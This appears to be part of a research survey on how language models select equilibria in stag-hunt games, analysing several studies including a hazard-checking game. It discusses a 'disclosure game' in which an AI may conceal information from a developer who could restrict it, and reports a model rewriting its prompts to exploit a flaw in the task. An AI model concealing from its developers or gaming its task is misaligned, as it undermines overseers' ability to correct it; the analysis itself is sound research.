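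This is a reason to report the threshold rather than the risk-dominant equilibrium when making an incentive claim. A reform that lowers the AI's threshold from 67% to 55% doesn't change which equilibrium is risk-dominant, but it would still produce more disclosure if AI systems behaved like these subjects.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance may not predict choices well even when they select the same equilibrium. In the 2×2 game of *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half of the subjects chose its strategy. The paper proposes a modified version of risk dominance to explain the other half's choices.

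### Stag hunts with language models

Earlier studies of language models in standard games usually tested three to seven models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Its standard stag hunt has the same payoffs as the disclosure game, and a "risky" version raises the belief threshold from 2/3 to 3/4. Payoff dominance selects stag in both versions, and risk dominance selects hare in both. Only an account based on the size of the basin predicts fewer stag choices in the risky version. Testing risk dominance would require a third version with a threshold below 1/2, where risk dominance selects stag.

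Affonso found that the models behaved similarly in coordination games, with coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. These rates are pooled over different games, and two models that both hunt hare count as having coordinated, so the rates do not show which equilibrium the models chose in the stag hunt.

The same study's results on cooperation are a useful control. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time for nine rounds and never in the tenth. Stag hunting by Claude Opus 4.6 would not show that it selects equilibria by payoff dominance, because it often cooperates where cooperation is not an equilibrium. Stag hunting by Gemini 3 Pro would be better evidence,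 since that model stops cooperating when cooperation no longer benefits it.

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied stag hunts in which players receive false information about each other. Two, three or five copies of one model announced "stag" or "hare" in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Each stag hunter got 4 if at least M players hunted stag and 0 otherwise, while each hare hunter always got 2. A program reversed some players' choices, both in the record shown to later players and in the calculation of the result, and had the model write a justification for each reversed choice.

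In groups of five where M was three, the agents' original choices would have made the hunt succeed in 97% of rounds when the program reversed one agent's choice, and in 78% when it reversed four. After the reversals, the success rate fell from 97% to 12%. Much of this fall results directly from the reversals, since reversing four agents' choices when all five choose stag leaves one hunter.

Each agent's prompt included an instruction to help the group coordinate on the "best equilibrium", which amounts to an instruction to use payoff dominance. The persistence of stag may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the agents' own way of selecting an equilibrium.

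The payoffs in this setting don't distinguish between the criteria. Liu and colleagues describe everyone hunting hare as the risk-dominant equilibrium. But with five agents and M at three, a stag hunter needs only two of the four others to hunt stag too. If each of them is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, that happens with probability 11/16, and hunting stag is worth 2.75 on average, more than hunting hare. The same calculation favours hare when M is four or five, so those settings could distinguish between the criteria.

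The study is more informative about beliefs. A simple rule estimates from the visible reports how likely the others are to hunt stag, and predicts stag if the estimate is above the break-even point. The rule matched between 83% and 85% of 2,852 choices, depending on how the estimate treats earlier rounds and past reliability, but only about 62% of the choices by Llama-3.1-8B. These figures need a baseline, because a model that always hunts stag would also match the rule whenever most reports were "stag". Agents whose choices the program left alone were also slow to protect themselves. When the program reversed the choices of four of the five agents, those it left alone averaged 1.44 per turn, although they could have had 2 by always hunting hare.

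### A game about checking a partner's hazard

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives a closer parallel to the disclosure game and reports data on how behaviour changes with the payoffs. Two agents each have a case with four options. Each option has a visible value, and one of the four is secretly unsafe. An agent can't check its own case but can pay to learn which option is unsafe in the other agent's case.

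Each agent first chooses QUERY or LOCAL. QUERY costs 0.10 and reveals the unsafe option in the partner's case, and the agent can then post a warning on a shared board. LOCAL earns 0.35 for answering an easy question about the agent's own case. Each agent then picks an option for its own case and earns 0.15 if it picks the most valuable safe option. If both agents pick the most valuable safe option in their own cases, each earns a further 0.50.

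To find the equilibria, Malenfant assumes that an agent that queries posts a correct warning, that its partner uses the warning, and that an agent without a warning picks wrongly. The table gives the payoffs of the agent that chooses the row.

| | Partner chooses QUERY | Partner chooses LOCAL |
|---|---|---|
| QUERY | 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 | −0.10 |
| LOCAL | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.35 |

The agent gets the 0.15 in the first column from its partner whichever action it chooses. The only gain from its own query is the team reward of 0.50, which requires the partner to query too. If the agent queries, it gives up 0.35 and loses another 0.10, whatever the partner does.

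Both agents choosing QUERY is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing LOCAL. An agent that deviates alone loses 0.05 from the first and 0.45 from the second. All-QUERY is payoff-dominant and all-LOCAL is risk-dominant, by a much wider margin than concealment in the disclosure game. If k is the query cost, QUERY is the better choice only when the chance that the partner queries is above

(0.35 + k)/0.50,

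which is 90% at a cost of 0.10.

When the query cost k is 0.15, the threshold reaches 100%, and above that no belief about the partner justifies a query. But each agent gets 0.65 − k from all-QUERY, which is more than the 0.35 from all-LOCAL as long as k is below 0.30. Raising k therefore changes the game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma above 0.15, and above 0.30 to a game where LOCAL is better for the agents both individually and together.

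Malenfant tested several models at nine costs, running 45 episodes per model at each cost. The table shows the share of opportunities in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 chose QUERY.

| Query cost | Belief threshold for QUERY | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 100% | 97% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 99% | 90% | 27% |
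| 0.15 | 100% | 99% | 87% | 6% |
| 0.20 | No belief is enough | 78% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.25 | No belief is enough | 80% | 56% | 1% |
| 0.30 | No belief is enough | 70% | 46% | 1% |
| 0.35 | No belief is enough | 44% | 36% | 1% |
| 0.40 | No belief is enough | 4% | 13% | 0% |

The rows for 0.20 and 0.25 show that Sol does not select equilibria by payoff dominance. Sol still queried about four times in five there, although All-QUERY is not an equilibrium and so no selection rule could have picked it. At 0.30, Sol queried in 70% of cases, although the two agents gain nothing by querying, even jointly. The row for 0.10 alone would suggest that Sol and Opus select equilibria by payoff dominance and Fable by risk dominance.

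### Which payoff the models were pursuing

Sol's behaviour makes more sense if it was trying to maximise the pair's average payoff rather than its own. With a query cost of k, that average is 0.65 − k if both query, 0.25 − k/2 if only one does and 0.35 if neither does. QUERY is then the better choice if the partner's chance of querying is above 0.20 + k, which is 30% at a cost of 0.10. All-QUERY remains an equilibrium at every cost in the table, but it is payoff-dominant and risk-dominant only below a cost of 0.30. Above that cost, all-LOCAL is dominant in both senses.

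Sol and Opus do query less than 50% of the time close to that point, Sol from a cost just above 0.30 and Opus from just below it. They followed the same pattern when Malenfant kept the cost at 0.10 and varied the team reward. With private payoffs, all-QUERY is an equilibrium only if the team reward is at least 0.45, but it becomes the better outcome for the pair's average payoff at 0.30. Sol queried in 0% of cases at a reward of 0.20, 67% at 0.30 and 90% at 0.40, while Opus queried in 2%, 33% and 89%.

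The instructions are further evidence of this. Malenfant also had models rewrite their own prompts to score higher. Several of the rewritten prompts restate the rules of the task and give the goal as choosing valuable safe options and helping the group avoid unsafe ones. A model that follows this group goal is not playing the game in the private payoff table. If this was the objective, the criteria agree at every cost except 0.30, where they tie, so we can't tell from the experiment which one Sol uses.

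In a second experiment, Malenfant told the models to maximise their private payoff and removed uncertainty about the partner by scripting it to always query. An agent's query therefore always led to team success, and its choice of LOCAL always prevented it. Malenfant varied the agent's share α of the team reward, and QUERY paid the agent more than LOCAL whenever α was above 0.35 + k. The experiment also included Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, and each model made 3,015 decisions.

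| Model | Chose QUERY when it paid less | Chose QUERY when it paid 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70% | 99% |
| Fable 5 | 98% | 100% |

When asked which action paid more, all five models were right at least 99.7% of the time, so the differences do not come from poor arithmetic. In a typical explanation, Fable acknowledged that LOCAL would pay 0.05 more but rejected it because the gain was too small to justify giving up its partner's safety.

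When the instructions made Sol's private payoff its objective, Sol never made a query that reduced that payoff. In the first experiment, it usually made such queries at costs from 0.20 to 0.30. The most likely explanation is that Sol took on a different objective in each experiment, so "Sol has an incentive to query" could be true in one and false in the other, even with the same cost and partner.

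Fable shifted in the opposite direction, from mostly choosing LOCAL in the first experiment to almost always choosing QUERY in the second, against its private interest. One possible reason is that the second experiment made the harm to the partner explicit and certain. Another is that pairs of Fable agents were bad at the rest of the task. Their queries seldom led to a correct choice by the partner, and they achieved no team success at any cost level. A query between two such agents costs 0.10, forgoes 0.35 and brings almost nothing. All-LOCAL was therefore their only equilibrium, whatever the payoff table implied, although there is no evidence that Fable foresaw this.

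Opus and Sol also responded differently to group size. When n agents form a ring and each can check the next one's case, an agent that cares about its private payoff should query only if it is more than 90% sure that all the others will. As the group grew from two to ten, Opus's query rate fell from 90% to 15%, much as the students' effort fell in large groups, while Sol's fell only from 100% to 96%. If each of the nine others in a group of ten queries independently with a probability of 96%, all nine do so only 69% of the time, so LOCAL is privately better. The query is still well worth making for the group's average score, however, because one agent bears the cost and all ten share the benefit.

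### Other explanations for an apparent selection rule

The stag hunt appears in many textbooks, so a model may have learned its recommended answer. Changing the story does not reliably keep a model from recognizing the game. In one of the prompts it wrote for itself, Muse Spark described the outcome in which both agents query as the "payoff-dominant equilibrium (Stag Hunt)", although the task concerned cases, hazards and warnings. A better precaution is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, as in the fourth game at the start of this section, and see whether the model's choice changes too.

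A prompt can also give a model the attitude that an experimenter wants to measure. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds the line "You are risk averse" to a stag hunt prompt and scores 15 decisions on an index from −1 (always stag) to 1 (always hare). This index can show how much the line changes the model's choices. In a test of risk dominance, however, the line would help produce the result being tested.

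The stag hunt prompt in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) labels the actions F and J, which avoids the associations of "stag" and "hare". It tells the model to act as a human player and to maximise its own total earnings over ten rounds, but these instructions can conflict. A model may choose hare to maximise its earnings or to imitate what a person would do. Because there are ten rounds, it may also choose stag early to encourage its partner to do so later. This prompt and the one that asked for the group's best equilibrium are both reasonable, but they test different things.

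A benchmark's scoring can include an implicit rule for selecting an equilibrium. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns one correct action to each game in a catalogue of 2×2 games. If a game has two equilibria and one is better for both players, the correct action is the one from that payoff-dominant equilibrium. In other games with more than one equilibrium, the correct action is the one with the best worst-case payoff. By that standard, an AI that conceals in the disclosure game has made a mistake, even if it thinks repair is only 50% likely and concealing is its best response to that belief.

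The catalogue also ranks outcomes without specifying how far apart they are, and the benchmark turns the ranks into equally spaced payoffs. In a symmetric stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player who deviates alone loses the same amount from either equilibrium, so risk dominance always gives a tie. Such games can't show whether a model follows risk dominance. The disclosure game differs from one of them only in its payoff for disclosing to a developer who restricts, which is 0 instead of 1. This difference makes concealment risk-dominant.

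Models may also end up playing a game that the experimenter did not mean to test. In Malenfant's original cases, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. When Muse rewrote its prompts to raise its score, its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3% and its team success rose from 22% to 100%. It had learned to choose LOCAL, assume that the most valuable option was unsafe, and pick the second most valuable. Two agents that do this get 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 from all-QUERY. An observer who recorded only the choices of LOCAL might have attributed them to risk dominance. When Malenfant broke the link between value and safety, team success fell to 12.5%, and to zero when the least valuable option was the unsafe one.

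Even a careful result for one model may not hold for its successor. In Affonso's study, cooperation rates fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who has measured how often a model discloses would need to measure again after an upgrade, even if the payoffs stayed the same.
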